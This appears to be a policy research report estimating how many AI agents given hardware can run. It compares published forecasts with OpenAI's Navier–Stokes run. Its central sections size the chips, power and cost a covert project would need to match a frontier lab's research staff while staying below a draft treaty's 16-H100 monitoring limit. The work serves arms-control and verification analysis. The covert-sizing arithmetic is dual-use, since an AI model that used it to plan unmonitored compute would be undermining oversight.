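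Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 7 million digital workers starts from the service OpenAI was already providing. Using press reports, Epoch AI put OpenAI's hardware at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with 44% of it serving models, which gives the 480,000 above. It then estimated the number of tokens GPT-5 produced each day in two ways:

From hardware: 10^25 operations ÷ 100–600 billion operations per token = roughly 10–100 trillion tokens

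From usage: 4 billion ChatGPT messages × 4,000 tokens × 1.25 to include API customers = 20 trillion tokens

The hardware estimate assumes that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters and that the chips achieve 5 to 30% of their peak arithmetic speed. Combining the two gives a median of 19 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI also converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first assumes that a person thinks at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's work by 80 million people. The second uses METR's software tasks, on which GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's work by 2.4 to 24 million people.

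The combined median is 7 million workers, or about 15 per H100-equivalent (0.07 H100-equivalents each). The 90% interval runs from 400,000 workers (1.2 H100-equivalents each) to 300 million (0.0016 each). Epoch AI says the brain method gives a result 500 times smaller than its own, but the published numbers differ by a factor of only about 60.

These workers exist only for tasks that GPT-5 could do. Epoch AI did not claim that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

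### From memory and bandwidth

Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, projects that the leading AI company will run 300,000 research agents in early 2027. Each would be a copy of a model with 10 trillion parameters, running at 230 tokens a second. Together they would use 6% of the company's computing power, which is 400,000 H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed, or 1.3 per copy. Measured by memory bandwidth, they would use twice as many.

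Dean assumes that the company will have designed its own chip, with 17.8 TB of memory and 720 TB/s of bandwidth, slightly more of both than an entire 72-GPU GB200 rack has today. One thousand of these chips are equivalent to 100,000 H100s, and Dean works out two extreme ways to use them.

At one extreme, the chips run as many copies as possible. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 5 TB of each chip's memory. Dean reserves 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for contexts. That is enough for 440 agents per chip with 20,000 tokens each, so the 1,000 chips run 440,000 agents. To write one token for every agent, a chip has to read all 16 TB of weights and contexts, and at 720 TB/s it can do this 45 times a second.

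At the other extreme, each copy runs as fast as possible. The model is spread over ten chips and serves only ten agents. The chips read 5.3 TB for each token at a combined 7,200 TB/s, so each agent writes 1,350 tokens a second. At this setting, 1,000 chips run only 1,000 agents. Each agent is 30 times as fast but needs 100 H100-equivalents instead of 0.23.

The same arithmetic reproduces Dean's main projection if every four chips share one copy of the weights and serve 300 agents. Each group of four reads 12.5 TB per token at 2,880 TB/s, which gives each agent 230 tokens a second. At this ratio, 4,000 chips run 300,000 agents.

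This calculation doesn't account for the arithmetic operations the chips must perform. A 10-trillion-parameter model needs about 20 trillion operations per token, so 300,000 agents at 230 tokens a second need 1.4 × 10^21 operations a second. At 8-bit precision, 400,000 H100-equivalents provide only 0.8 × 10^21. Even if the chips were twice as fast at 4 bits, they would have to reach 86% of their peak speed, whereas Epoch AI found that 65% was realistic for Kimi K2.5. Dean also acknowledges that the projection doesn't fully account for communication between chips.

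### OpenAI's 10,000 agents

Everything so far is a calculation, but OpenAI has also disclosed the size of a population it ran. In September 2026 its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. They reached the solution after about 88 hours, and work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens:

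Output per agent-hour = 130 billion ÷ (10,000 × 88) = about 148,000 tokens

That is 41 tokens a second per agent, almost twice the working rate for coding agents, as expected for theoretical work. The true rate may be higher, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through, so fewer than 10,000 may have been running at the start.

OpenAI did not say how many chips the agents used, but their output allows a rough estimate. Together they wrote 410,000 tokens a second, close to Epoch AI's estimate for one GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 with short contexts. In benchmarks, a rack has produced about a quarter of that, so a model of Kimi K2.6's size would have needed one to four racks. If OpenAI's model has 450 billion active parameters, as Nesov guesses for Claude Opus 4, it would have needed about 14 times as many racks, or 1,000 to 4,000 chips. That is 0.1 to 0.4 chips per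 agent, and long contexts would raise the number.

The reported cost allows for more chips. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". At an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour, $5 million would pay for 14,000 chips for 88 hours, or 1.4 per agent. But the executives may have been using list prices, which would imply fewer chips. Willison calculates that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, so the share for Navier–Stokes would be $6.5 million. With input included, the list price would have been about $33 million if the agents had read as much as coding agents do.

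The run took 880,000 agent-hours, equal to the working hours of 500 people for a year. No one knows how long the problem would have taken human mathematicians, so those hours can't be converted into researcher-equivalents. Unlike AI researchers, the agents didn't have to wait for training runs and could have software check the finished proof. People also helped by giving different groups of agents different versions of the question and passing the best ideas between groups.

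A much smaller group of agents had earlier solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI says this took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or roughly 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the later effort.

### The estimates compared

The table averages each worker's tokens over 24 hours. The last row is inferred from OpenAI's output and costs.

| Estimate | Model size | What counts as one worker | Tokens per second per worker | Tokens per second per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents per worker |
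|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 500 billion parameters | A running copy | 10 | 400 | 0.025 |
| Situational Awareness | Not stated | Human thought at 100 tokens a minute | 1.7 | 29 | 0.06 |
| Brain method, with Epoch AI's fleet | Not used | 10^15 operations a second | Not used | Not used | 4 |
| *Counting AGIs*, 2030 | 100 times GPT-4 | Human typing, or 10 words a second | 1.2–13 | 2.6 | 0.5–5 |
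| Epoch AI | 50–300 billion active | Eight hours of human work a day | 31 | 460 | 0.07 |
| AI 2027 | 10 trillion parameters | A running copy | 230 | 170 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes | Not disclosed | A running agent | 41 | 12–160 | 0.3–3.5 |

The results range from 0.025 to 5 H100-equivalents per worker, a factor of 200. Much of the spread comes from different definitions of a worker. AI 2027's estimate seems to be almost 20 times Epoch AI's, but each of its AI copies produces about 170 words a second. If human thought runs at about 10 words a second, as Dean assumes, each copy does the thinking of 17 people. That works out to 0.08 H100-equivalents per person, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate. It would be a third of that if each person thought for only eight hours a day.

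Model size and efficiency account for most of the differences in tokens per chip, and they can offset each other. Dean's model needs 33 to 200 times as much arithmetic per token as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Yet Dean's chips produce only 2.7 times fewer tokens, because in the calculation they run close to their peak speed. If they achieved 15% of their 4-bit peak, which is within the range Epoch AI assumes for OpenAI, each copy would need about 8 H100-equivalents instead of 1.3.

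The number of workers also depends on which tokens are counted. At the working rates and an exchange rate of 10, a workday takes 6.4 million output tokens, so Epoch AI's 19 trillion tokens would supply 3 million workers. If fresh input is counted too, a workday takes 86 million tokens, and the same total would supply only 220,000 workers, at 2.2 H100-equivalents each. That number of workers is below the low end of Epoch AI's interval.

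### Which assumptions have held up

Models have grown much less than forecasters expected. Davidson assumed that each generation would have ten times as many parameters as the last. Dean derived 10 trillion active parameters from a training run of 2 × 10^28 operations, due to finish in early 2027. That run would take more than 200 times as much computing as most of 2026's Claude models did. Kimi K3 has about a hundredth as many active parameters as Dean expected, and Claude Opus 4 has less than a twentieth, if Nesov is right.

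Contexts have become longer but take up less memory. Dean allowed 25 GB for a context of 20,000 tokens, or 1.25 MB per token. With Kimi K2.6, the median AgentX request is seven times as long but takes a fifth of the memory. The early estimates based on training chips did not include memory for contexts.

Aschenbrenner's assumption that the price of frontier tokens would stay about the same has held up fairly well. GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 per million output tokens in 2024, and GPT-6 Astra costs $50. The assumption of 6,000 tokens per hour of human work has held up less well. Today's agents produce 80,000 output tokens an hour, and at an exchange rate of 10 agent-hours per human hour, they need 800,000 tokens to do an hour of human work. Using that number would reduce Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers to about 750,000.

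Davidson's method goes wrong in a similar way when applied to today's agents. If training Claude Opus 4 took 7 × 10^25 operations, as Nesov guesses, and lasted 100 days, the method implies that the same chips could run 900,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. But an agent at the working rate needs the model to process about 300 tokens a second, most of them fresh input, which cuts the number to about 30,000 agents. Attention over long contexts would reduce it further.

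AI 2027 projects 300,000 copies in early 2027, which could still happen, but the largest population OpenAI has described is a thirtieth of that. AI 2027's estimate of the hardware per agent is closer to current measurements. vLLM's tests on GB300s imply 0.18 H100-equivalents per working agent with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.25 with Kimi K3. Dean's estimate of 1.3 is near the upper figure because he assumed a far too large model and far too efficient chips, and these errors roughly cancel.

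## The number of chips for a covert effort, worked through

Suppose a covert project already has a finished model and wants its agents to supply as much research labour as the staff of one frontier laboratory. The calculation starts from these inputs:

| Input | Base value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers to match | 1,000 | Scher's estimate of technical staff, divided among the leading companies |
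| Working hours | 1,752 a year | A 40-hour week for about 44 weeks |
| Exchange rate | 10 agent-hours per human hour | METR's NanoGPT test and OpenAI's staff survey |
| Tokens per agent-hour | 80,000 output, 1 million fresh input, 20 million reused input | Usage data from Zhu and colleagues, SyFI and SemiAnalysis |
| Context length | 142,000 tokens | Median request in AgentX |
| Model | 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion active | Kimi K2.6 |
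| Chip | GB200, in racks of 72 | Epoch AI's serving calculation |

The first line of the formula gives the number of agents:

Concurrent agents = 1,000 × (1,752 ÷ 8,760) × 10 = 2,000

For a laboratory with 2,000 researchers, this number and all the chip counts below would double.

The table includes Kimi K2.6 because of its size and published design. The exchange rate comes from tests of stronger models, so the estimate assumes the project has a newer model, about the size of Kimi K2.6, that can do the same work as GPT-5.5. It also assumes that people choose the experiments, since nobody has shown that any number of agents can replace them in that role.

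### Chips for 2,000 agents

Memory, bandwidth and arithmetic each limit how many agents a rack can run, and the lowest limit applies.

The memory limit is 36 agents per chip, because a rack has room for about 2,580 contexts of 5 GB each.

Bandwidth matters most when the model writes one token per pass. At 35 tokens a second, each pass can last 28.6 milliseconds, of which 5 are fixed overhead. In the remaining 23.6 milliseconds, the rack can read 4.1 TB at 30% of its peak bandwidth, which is enough for the weights and about 700 contexts. About 10 agents per chip can therefore write at once. Agents spend about half their time writing at this speed, so each chip could serve about 20. With speculative decoding, the model writes about three tokens per pass, which raises the number of agents per chip that bandwidth allows well above the number that memory allows.

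Arithmetic is the tightest limit once speculative decoding is in use. Processing an agent's million fresh tokens takes 1.7 seconds of the rack's time. Each token the model writes needs roughly 1.4 trillion operations for attention, about four times as many as a token it reads, and the model checks about four guesses for every three tokens it keeps. Writing 80,000 tokens therefore takes another 0.7 seconds:

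Rack time per agent-hour = 1.7 + 0.7 = 2.4 seconds

Agents per rack = 3,600 ÷ 2.4 = 1,500, or 21 per chip

Chips = 2,000 ÷ 21 = about 95

Fresh input accounts for 70% of that time. If unattended agents needed half as much of it, the rack time would fall to about 1.55 seconds and the number of chips would fall by about a third. The base case assumes the full million of fresh input as a precaution.

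Real servers fall well short of this result. In benchmarks with short contexts, a GB200 rack produced about a quarter of the output that the same kind of formula predicts for agents writing at 35 tokens a second. If we assume the same shortfall for long contexts, each chip runs about 5 agents, and the effort needs about 400 chips. For comparison, vLLM's tests on the newer GB300 imply 2 agents per chip for Kimi K3 and 14 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

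Five agents per chip is a cautious figure, because another of Epoch AI's estimates allows almost as many even if the server never reuses a context. With 128,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request, 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s could write 500 million tokens a second, or about 147 per chip. One chip could then handle about 530 requests an hour, enough for four agents that make 130 each. A server that performed as well as the formula predicts could therefore run 2,000 agents on about 500 chips.

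The project also needs some spare capacity. If 2,000 agents each write 41% of the time, independently of one another, the number writing at once averages 820 and usually stays between 780 and 860. A large fleet therefore smooths out most of the variation by itself. But agents don't always act independently. One may launch several subagents together, and after a fault all of them may return at once with contexts that the server has to rebuild. Suppose the project keeps 20% of its capacity free for such surges, and that 10% of its chips are out of service at any time:

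Chips = 400 ÷ (0.8 × 0.9) = about 560

GB200s of this kind come in racks of 72, so the base case needs eight racks, or 576 chips. A project whose servers matched the formula would need only two racks.

### Larger models and older chips

Kimi K3 gives a better estimate of the chips needed for a model closer in size to the strongest ones. Quilici and colleagues use it as an open stand-in for Claude Mythos and Fable 5, which they place in the same range of total parameters. At 2 agents per GB300, 2,000 agents need 1,000 chips. The same allowances for surges and repairs raise this to about 1,390 chips, or 20 racks.

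V4 Pro needs far fewer chips than Kimi K2.6, despite having more parameters, because its attention takes much less arithmetic. At 14 agents per chip, 2,000 agents need about 143 GB300s, or 200 with the allowances, which is three racks.

Using Hopper chips multiplies the number of chips needed by roughly 10 to 40. V4 Pro would need 2,000 to 8,000 H200s instead of 200 GB300s, and Kimi K3 would need 14,000 to 56,000 H200s. Because of its size, Kimi K3 is probably near the top of its range.

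### What 16 H100s could run

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published at MIRI in November 2025 would prohibit more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, which is too little for Kimi K3 but enough for any of the smaller models below.

| Model | Memory left after the weights | Contexts that fit | Agents the chips could run |
|---|---|---|---|
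| Kimi K2.6 | 780 GB | 155 | About 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 390 GB | 70 | 6 to 22 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, two copies | 960 GB | 170 | 20 to 80 |

An agent-hour of Kimi K2.6 takes about 5.7 × 10^17 operations. H100s have no 4-bit arithmetic, so they do all of these operations at 8-bit speed or slower. Sixteen H100s at 65% efficiency would take 27 seconds per agent-hour, which allows 130 agents. A quarter of that is about 30 agents, and software poorly tuned for the H100 could lower the number further.

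The V4 Pro range comes from dividing 14 agents per GB300 by 10 and by 40. V4-Flash needs a little over a quarter of V4 Pro's arithmetic per token, so its range assumes that the chips could run almost four times as many agents. The count of contexts for V4-Flash assumes that each context takes as much memory as it does with V4 Pro, which is probably an overestimate.

At an exchange rate of 10 agent-hours per human hour, two agents running all year replace one researcher. Sixteen H100s running Kimi K2.6 or V4 Pro would therefore do the defined work of about 3 to 15 researchers. With V4-Flash, they would do the work of 10 to 40 researchers if that model were as useful per hour as the larger ones, but 2 to 8 if it needed 50 agent-hours per human hour.

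Newer chips can run more agents within the same limit. Six GB300s count as fewer than 16 H100-equivalents and could run up to 84 V4 Pro agents, equivalent to about 40 researchers. That is only 4% of a laboratory of 1,000 researchers, but it would be a substantial research group.

### A check from OpenAI's spending

OpenAI's published spending gives a separate estimate of the hardware behind each researcher. Its median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August, OpenAI valued that use at more than $600 a day at list prices. The Rundown AI puts the figure at $2,400 a day for October. Epoch AI found that this spending had recently been doubling about once a month, which is consistent with a fourfold rise from mid-August to October.

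More agent time explains only part of the rise in spending, so growth in spending overstates growth in the number of agents. Runtime per researcher grew from 3.1 to 5.7 agent-workdays a day, a factor of 1.8, so the cost of each agent-hour must have risen by a factor of about 2.2. A change of model could account for most of that increase, because GPT-6 Astra, new in September, costs $1 per million reused input tokens, while GPT-5.5 costs about $0.50.

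The trend also can't continue for long. Twelve more monthly doublings would take the median researcher from $2,400 a day to nearly $10 million.

Converting dollars to chips requires a rental price. At $500,000 for 16, the price that Scher and colleagues give for 2025, an H100 costs about $31,000. Spread over four years, that is $0.89 an hour. Electricity, buildings, repairs and the owner's profit might bring the rent to about $2. A GB200 or GB300 is worth more, and $4 an hour is a reasonable assumption. If the whole list price went on renting chips, then:

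Chips per researcher, August = $600 ÷ 24 hours ÷ $4 = about 6

Chips per researcher, October = $2,400 ÷ 24 hours ÷ $4 = 25

Part of the list price is the seller's margin, and serving a model can be profitable even if the profit doesn't cover the cost of developing it. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* found that the gross profit from GPT-5 during its four months in service probably did not cover OpenAI's research and development costs in the four months before its launch. With a margin of 50%, the October figure falls to about 12 chips per researcher, and with 80%, to 5. For 1,000 researchers, the range is 5,000 to 25,000 chips, or 9 to 43 times the 576 in the base case.

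### Where the difference comes from

Nearly all of the gap must come from how much compute each agent-hour uses, because the number of agents per researcher is almost the same. OpenAI's October runtime is equivalent to 1.9 agents per researcher running round the clock, and the base case has 2.

The table converts several prices to chips at $4 per chip-hour, with no allowance for the seller's margin. Three rows apply list prices to the tokens a typical agent uses in an hour. The Kimi K2.6 row relies on Epoch AI's calculation that $300 buys 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, including the cost of input tokens. Kimi K2.6 is therefore a fifth of the price of Claude, with which the agents in the Washington data would have cost $14.50 an hour.

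| Basis | Cost per agent-hour | Chips per agent | Chips for 2,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's researchers, October | $53 | 13 | 26,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, list price | $34 | 8.5 | 17,000 |
| Steinberger's agents, fast mode | $18 | 4.5 | 9,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, list price | $4.80 | 1.2 | 2,400 |
| Kimi K2.6, list price | $2.90 | 0.7 | 1,500 |
| Base case, cost of chips only | $1.15 | 0.3 | 576 |

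For the same model, the market price and the serving calculation differ by a factor of about 2.5. The host's profit, its idle hours, and customers who want faster output could account for the difference. The base case may be somewhat low, but is unlikely to be off by a factor of ten.

Most of the gap is between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-6 Astra, which costs almost 12 times as much per agent-hour. Prices alone can't show how much of the difference is profit margin and how much comes from a larger model, but size could account for a lot of it. If GPT-6 Astra had 450 billion active parameters, Nesov's guess for Claude Opus 4, it would have more than four times as many as Kimi K3. Scaling Kimi K3's 1,390 chips in proportion gives about 6,000, which is within the range estimated from spending.

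A covert project would need as many chips if its research required a model that large. But GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's overall benchmark score within eleven weeks at about a seventh of the price. Even if OpenAI made no profit on Sol, 2,000 Sol agents would need only about 2,400 chips.

Fast service could also account for some of the spending, and it requires more chips. In the GB200 benchmarks, going from 64 to 103 tokens a second took about six times as many chips for the same total output. OpenAI hasn't published how much of its researchers' use is in fast mode. An unattended fleet could avoid most of this extra chip use.

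Heavy users make the gap wider, because an estimate based on the median researcher leaves out much of what they use. In August, the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, according to OpenAI. The top tenth therefore added at least $700 to the average per researcher, and the next 40%, who each spent at least the median of $600, added at least $240. The average must have been at least $940, more than 50% above the median. Udinmwen reports that top researchers now spend as much as $23,000 a day, which would pay for 18 agents running round the clock at October's $53 per agent-hour.

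High spending doesn't show that the agents replaced an equal amount of labour. Pike's *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* describes a team that discovered it was spending $10,000 a week on agents, about the price of a good engineer. The team cut the bill sharply within a couple of days and kept most of its speed. OpenAI's researchers have less reason to economise because their employer supplies the tokens. The same was true of Steinberger, whose $1.3 million bill OpenAI covered, according to *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* in Tom's Hardware.

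Anthropic has published a measure closer to how much labour AI replaces. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The index weights tasks by how long they would take people, though Claude supplied some of the ratings. If OpenAI's agents do a similar share of the work, its spending per researcher pays for much less than a whole researcher's labour. Replacing the whole staff at OpenAI's present efficiency would then take more chips than an estimate based on that spending, provided the agents could do the remaining work at all.

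The serving calculation is the better guide for a project that can do its research with a model like Kimi K2.6 or V4 Pro, because it counts the chips such a model would occupy. The spending figures are more relevant to a project that needs the largest models or fast output, and they support an estimate of thousands of chips, perhaps more than 10,000.

### Power and cost

Quilici and colleagues ran their tests on more than 1,000 chips of several generations, which together draw about 2 megawatts, or about 2 kilowatts per chip including its share of the rest of the server. The table uses this average for every fleet, though older chips draw less than newer ones. In the table, an H200 costs the same as an H100, $31,000 to buy or $2 an hour to rent, and a GB200 or GB300 costs twice as much.

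| Fleet for 2,000 agents | Chips | Power | Purchase price | Rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro on GB300s | 216 | 0.4 MW | $14 million | $8 million |
| Kimi K2.6 on GB200s | 576 | 1.2 MW | $36 million | $20 million |
| Kimi K3 on GB300s | 1,440 | 2.9 MW | $90 million | $50 million |
| V4 Pro on H200s | 2,000–8,000 | 4–16 MW | $60–250 million | $35–140 million |

The higher estimates, which are based on spending, are 5,000 to 25,000 GB300s. A fleet that size would draw 10 to 50 megawatts and cost $175 million to $875 million a year to rent. At the low end, 16 H100s would draw about 30 kilowatts and cost $280,000 a year.

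Electricity is a small part of the expense. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the base-case fleet would use about $1 million worth a year, compared with $20 million in rent.

The rent is also small compared with salaries. At the $150 an hour that METR used for human labour, 1,000 researchers working 1,752 hours each would cost $263 million a year, 13 times as much as the base-case fleet. The fleet would also be a minor expense for a frontier company. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. At that rate, the company spends the fleet's annual rent of $20 million in less than five hours.

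## How far the answer moves when the assumptions change

The number of chips is a product of uncertain factors, so an error in any one of them scales the whole answer:

Chips = researchers × 0.2 × exchange rate ÷ agents per chip ÷ 0.72

The 0.2 is the share of the year that a researcher works, and the 0.72 allows for surges and repairs. With 1,000 researchers, an exchange rate of 10, and 5 agents per GB200, the result is about 560 chips before rounding up to whole racks.

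### One factor at a time

Each row of the table changes one factor and holds the rest at their central values. "Low" and "high" refer to the resulting number of chips. The last column is the high count divided by the low count.

| Factor | Low | Central | High | Chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate | 1 | 10 | 50 | 56–2,800 | 50 |
| Type of chip | GB300 | GB200 | H100 or H200 | 370–5,600 | 15 |
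| Model | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 | 300–2,100 | 7 |
| Researchers to match | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 280–1,700 | 6 |
| Utilization, as a share of peak arithmetic | 30% | 16% | 5% | 300–1,800 | 6 |
| Average context, in tokens | 60,000 | 142,000 | 226,000 | 260–870 | 3.4 |
| Prefix reuse | 97.6% | 95% | 90% | 360–1,000 | 2.8 |
| Precision of weights and attention | 4-bit and 8-bit | 4-bit and 8-bit | 8-bit and 16-bit | 560–1,100 | 2 |
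| Writing speed, in tokens per second | 10 | 35 | 64 | 540–780 | 1.4 |

The exchange rate has the widest range. It could be as low as 1 for a very good agent on well-defined work, or as high as 50 for a project that has to use released weights. Epoch AI estimates that frontier laboratories employ around 10,000 people in total, not all of them researchers, which fits a staff of 500 to 3,000 at one laboratory.

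For the high value for the type of chip, the table assumes that a project would need ten times as many Hopper chips as GB200s. This is a compromise between two estimates. By arithmetic alone, a GB200 running Kimi K2.6 does a little under three times the work of an H100. In tests with V4 Pro, a GB300 supported 41 times as many agents as an H200. The tests may overstate the gap because, according to Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), Nvidia tuned the GB300 set-up, but the testers configured the H200 themselves and may have left more of its performance unused.

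The estimate also assumes that a GB300 does 1.5 times the work of a GB200, in proportion to its memory, and uses this ratio to convert the GB300 results for V4 Pro and Kimi K3. SemiAnalysis measured a ratio as high as 2.83 with V4 Pro, but only at the most favourable settings.

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful work. Five agents per chip corresponds to about 16%. The 5% to 30% range is what Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI, based partly on its estimates for two open models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. At the 65% utilization in Epoch AI's calibrated formula, a fleet would need only 140 chips.

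Context length and prefix reuse matter less. The low value for context assumes that agents compact their context at 100,000 tokens, and the high value is the average for Claude in the SyFI data. Artificial Analysis's test with a different model suggests a similar sensitivity. According to NVIDIA, the average input in that test was about 27,000 tokens, a fifth of the AgentX median, and a GB300 served about four times as many agents as at the working rate. Part of the difference is because the test agents wrote more slowly than those in vLLM's runs.

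Storing Kimi K2.6's weights at 8 bits would add only about 7% to the number of chips, because most of the arithmetic in long contexts is attention. The doubling in the table comes from running attention at 16 bits.

Some plausible mistakes and choices would put the chip count well outside these ranges. With the routing fault that cut reuse to 28.8%, the population would need about 6,000 chips. Agents that write at 103 tokens a second would need about 4,700 chips for the same total output, and a model with 450 billion active parameters would need about 9,000.

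### Combining the ranges

Multiplying all the low values together, or all the high ones, exaggerates the uncertainty, because independent factors rarely all err in the same direction. Logarithms give a better way to combine them. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and when independent quantities are added, their variances add. So if *w* is the logarithm of a factor's high value divided by its low one:

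*w* = log₁₀(high ÷ low)

Combined *w* = √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + *w*₃² + …)

The rule works if each range covers the same share of the possibilities, such as 90%, and each factor is roughly log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Many quantities in this subject are roughly log-normal, including input lengths, as Quilici and colleagues found. In their V4 Pro runs, the median input was 88,000 tokens and the 90th percentile was 272,000. A log-normal curve through those two points has a 99th percentile of 682,000, close to the measured 675,000. The curve's average is 130,000, so a server sized for the median request would be too small by about a third.

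Consider first a project that has already chosen its model, chips, precision and writing speed. Five factors remain uncertain:

| Factor | Ratio | *w* | *w*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate | 50 | 1.70 | 2.89 |
| Researchers to match | 6 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Utilization | 6 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Average context | 3.4 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Prefix reuse | 2.8 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Combined | 140 | 2.14 | 4.58 |

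The project would need between 50 and 7,000 chips when the ranges for all the factors are combined. The high end is about 140 times the low end, or a factor of 12 either side of the middle estimate of 580. That estimate uses the middle of each factor's range, calculated as the square root of low times high, which raises it slightly from 560. Multiplying the extremes would have given a range of about 5 to 75,000.

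An inspector who knows nothing about the project also has to count the project's choices as uncertain factors. With all nine factors, *w* rises to 2.61, a factor of 20 either side of the middle. The middle also rises, to about 3,500 chips, mainly because the table's alternatives to the GB200 include much worse chips and only one that is slightly better. The range is roughly 170 to 70,000 chips. Knowing which chips the project has would narrow this range more than knowing any other choice.

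These ranges are only as reliable as the judgement that each input range covers 90% of the possibilities. A reader who thinks the exchange rate could be 100 can change that row and repeat the calculation in a minute.

### Factors that move together

The factors aren't fully independent, and the clearest example is model size and the exchange rate between agent-hours and human hours. DeepSeek V4-Flash needs a little over a quarter of V4 Pro's arithmetic per token, so 2,000 agents would take about 80 GB200s instead of 300. But if V4-Flash needed 50 agent-hours to match a human hour and V4 Pro needed 10, the project would have to run 10,000 V4-Flash agents on about 400 chips, more than V4 Pro would need for the same work.

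Correlation adds another term to the sum of squares for each pair of factors, where ρ is their correlation:

2 × ρ × *w*₁ × *w*₂

If the correlation ρ between the exchange rate and the number of chips the model needs is −0.5, the correlation term is 2 × (−0.5) × 1.70 × 0.85 = −1.4. The range for the inspector then narrows from a factor of 20 on each side to a factor of 14.

Other correlations widen the range. Older chips have less memory, so their servers discard more contexts and reuse less input, and engineers have spent less time tuning software for them. If the type of chip has a correlation of 0.5 with both utilization and reuse, the two extra terms add 1.4, which cancels the narrowing. The factor of 20 is therefore a fair summary, although nobody has measured any of these correlations.

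One chip's advantage over another also depends on writing speed. NVIDIA measured Rubin's 30-fold advantage over the GB300 at 160 tokens a second per user, far above the 35 assumed here.

### What is measured and what is guessed

Memory and bandwidth are known from chip specifications, and researchers have measured throughput, context length and reuse on real traffic, though these measurements also depend on assumptions. AgentX replays the timing of real sessions but fills them with synthetic text, so testers have to set by hand how many guessed tokens the model accepts in speculative decoding. It also caps every pause at five minutes, whereas a research agent may wait hours for a training run.

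Software changes also affect the measured figures. Quilici and colleagues describe a fix to SGLang that stopped the server from compiling new code for each context length, which raised output by 27% with 384 sessions. A change to AMD's software doubled output for the GLM-5.2 model under heavy load. Results from early 2026 may therefore understate what the same chips can do now.

The exchange rate is much closer to a guess, because it depends on an estimate of what human progress costs. METR (2026) warns that its figure of about $2,500 for each 1% gain on NanoGPT could be much too high or too low. The run by Claude Opus 4.8 would imply 12 agent-hours per human hour if the figure were $1,000, and 1.2 if it were $10,000.

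The rate also changes with the amount of work. METR uses an "apple-picking" model, in which agents can find only some kinds of improvement and soon use up the easy ones. This explains why running an agent twice doesn't produce twice the gain. The 120 agent-hours of the Opus 4.8 run gave a rate of 5. If another 120 produced half as much gain, the rate for the whole run would rise to 6.7. The rate could climb far higher if a fleet worked on one problem for months, but might not if the fleet had many fresh problems to work on.

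How much extra copies add is just as uncertain. With the illustrative parallelization exponents used earlier, matching 1,000 people took between 420 and 3,200 agents, assuming one agent working alone matched one person. Including this as a sixth uncertain factor widens the project's range from a factor of 12 in each direction to a factor of 14.

The exchange rate accounts for 63% of the combined variance in the five-factor case. If it were known to be exactly 10, the uncertainty would shrink from a factor of 12 in either direction to a factor of 4.5, or a range of 180 to 3,700 chips. Knowing context length and prefix reuse exactly would only reduce the factor from 12 to 10. Better tests of how much research agents can do without people would therefore narrow the estimate far more than further measurements of their token use.

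### How Epoch AI handled the same problem

Published uncertainty analyses of inference demand are rare. The fullest underlies Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers. Epoch AI gave each input an interval, such as 800,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI's total hardware. The upper end of the resulting 90% interval is 750 times the lower end.

The rule for adding logarithms approximately reproduces part of this result. It combines the ranges for hardware, parameters and utilization, which have ratios of 1.75, 6 and 6, into a range with a ratio of 13. Epoch AI's own range for tokens from hardware, rounded to 10 to 100 trillion a day, has a ratio of 10.

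Epoch AI also had two methods for estimating tokens and two for converting them to workers. It combined each pair as a mixture, taking some simulated values from one method and some from the other, so the final interval reflects the disagreement that averaging would have hidden. This matters most for the conversion to workers, where the method based on human thinking speed and the one based on METR's tasks give results up to 33 times apart. Epoch AI attributes this gap to the value of a model's token varying with the task. For instance, GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than the thinking-speed method would count for a person doing the same translation.

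The same technique would suit the exchange rate. METR's test and OpenAI's staff survey both happen to give about 10, but they measure different things, and averaging would not reduce the uncertainty about which one applies.

Epoch AI estimated global serving capacity under three scenarios, each with a different context length, and reported all three answers. Scenarios suit quantities that an operator can choose, such as context length, because it is hard to justify a probability distribution over someone else's decisions.

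### A moving target

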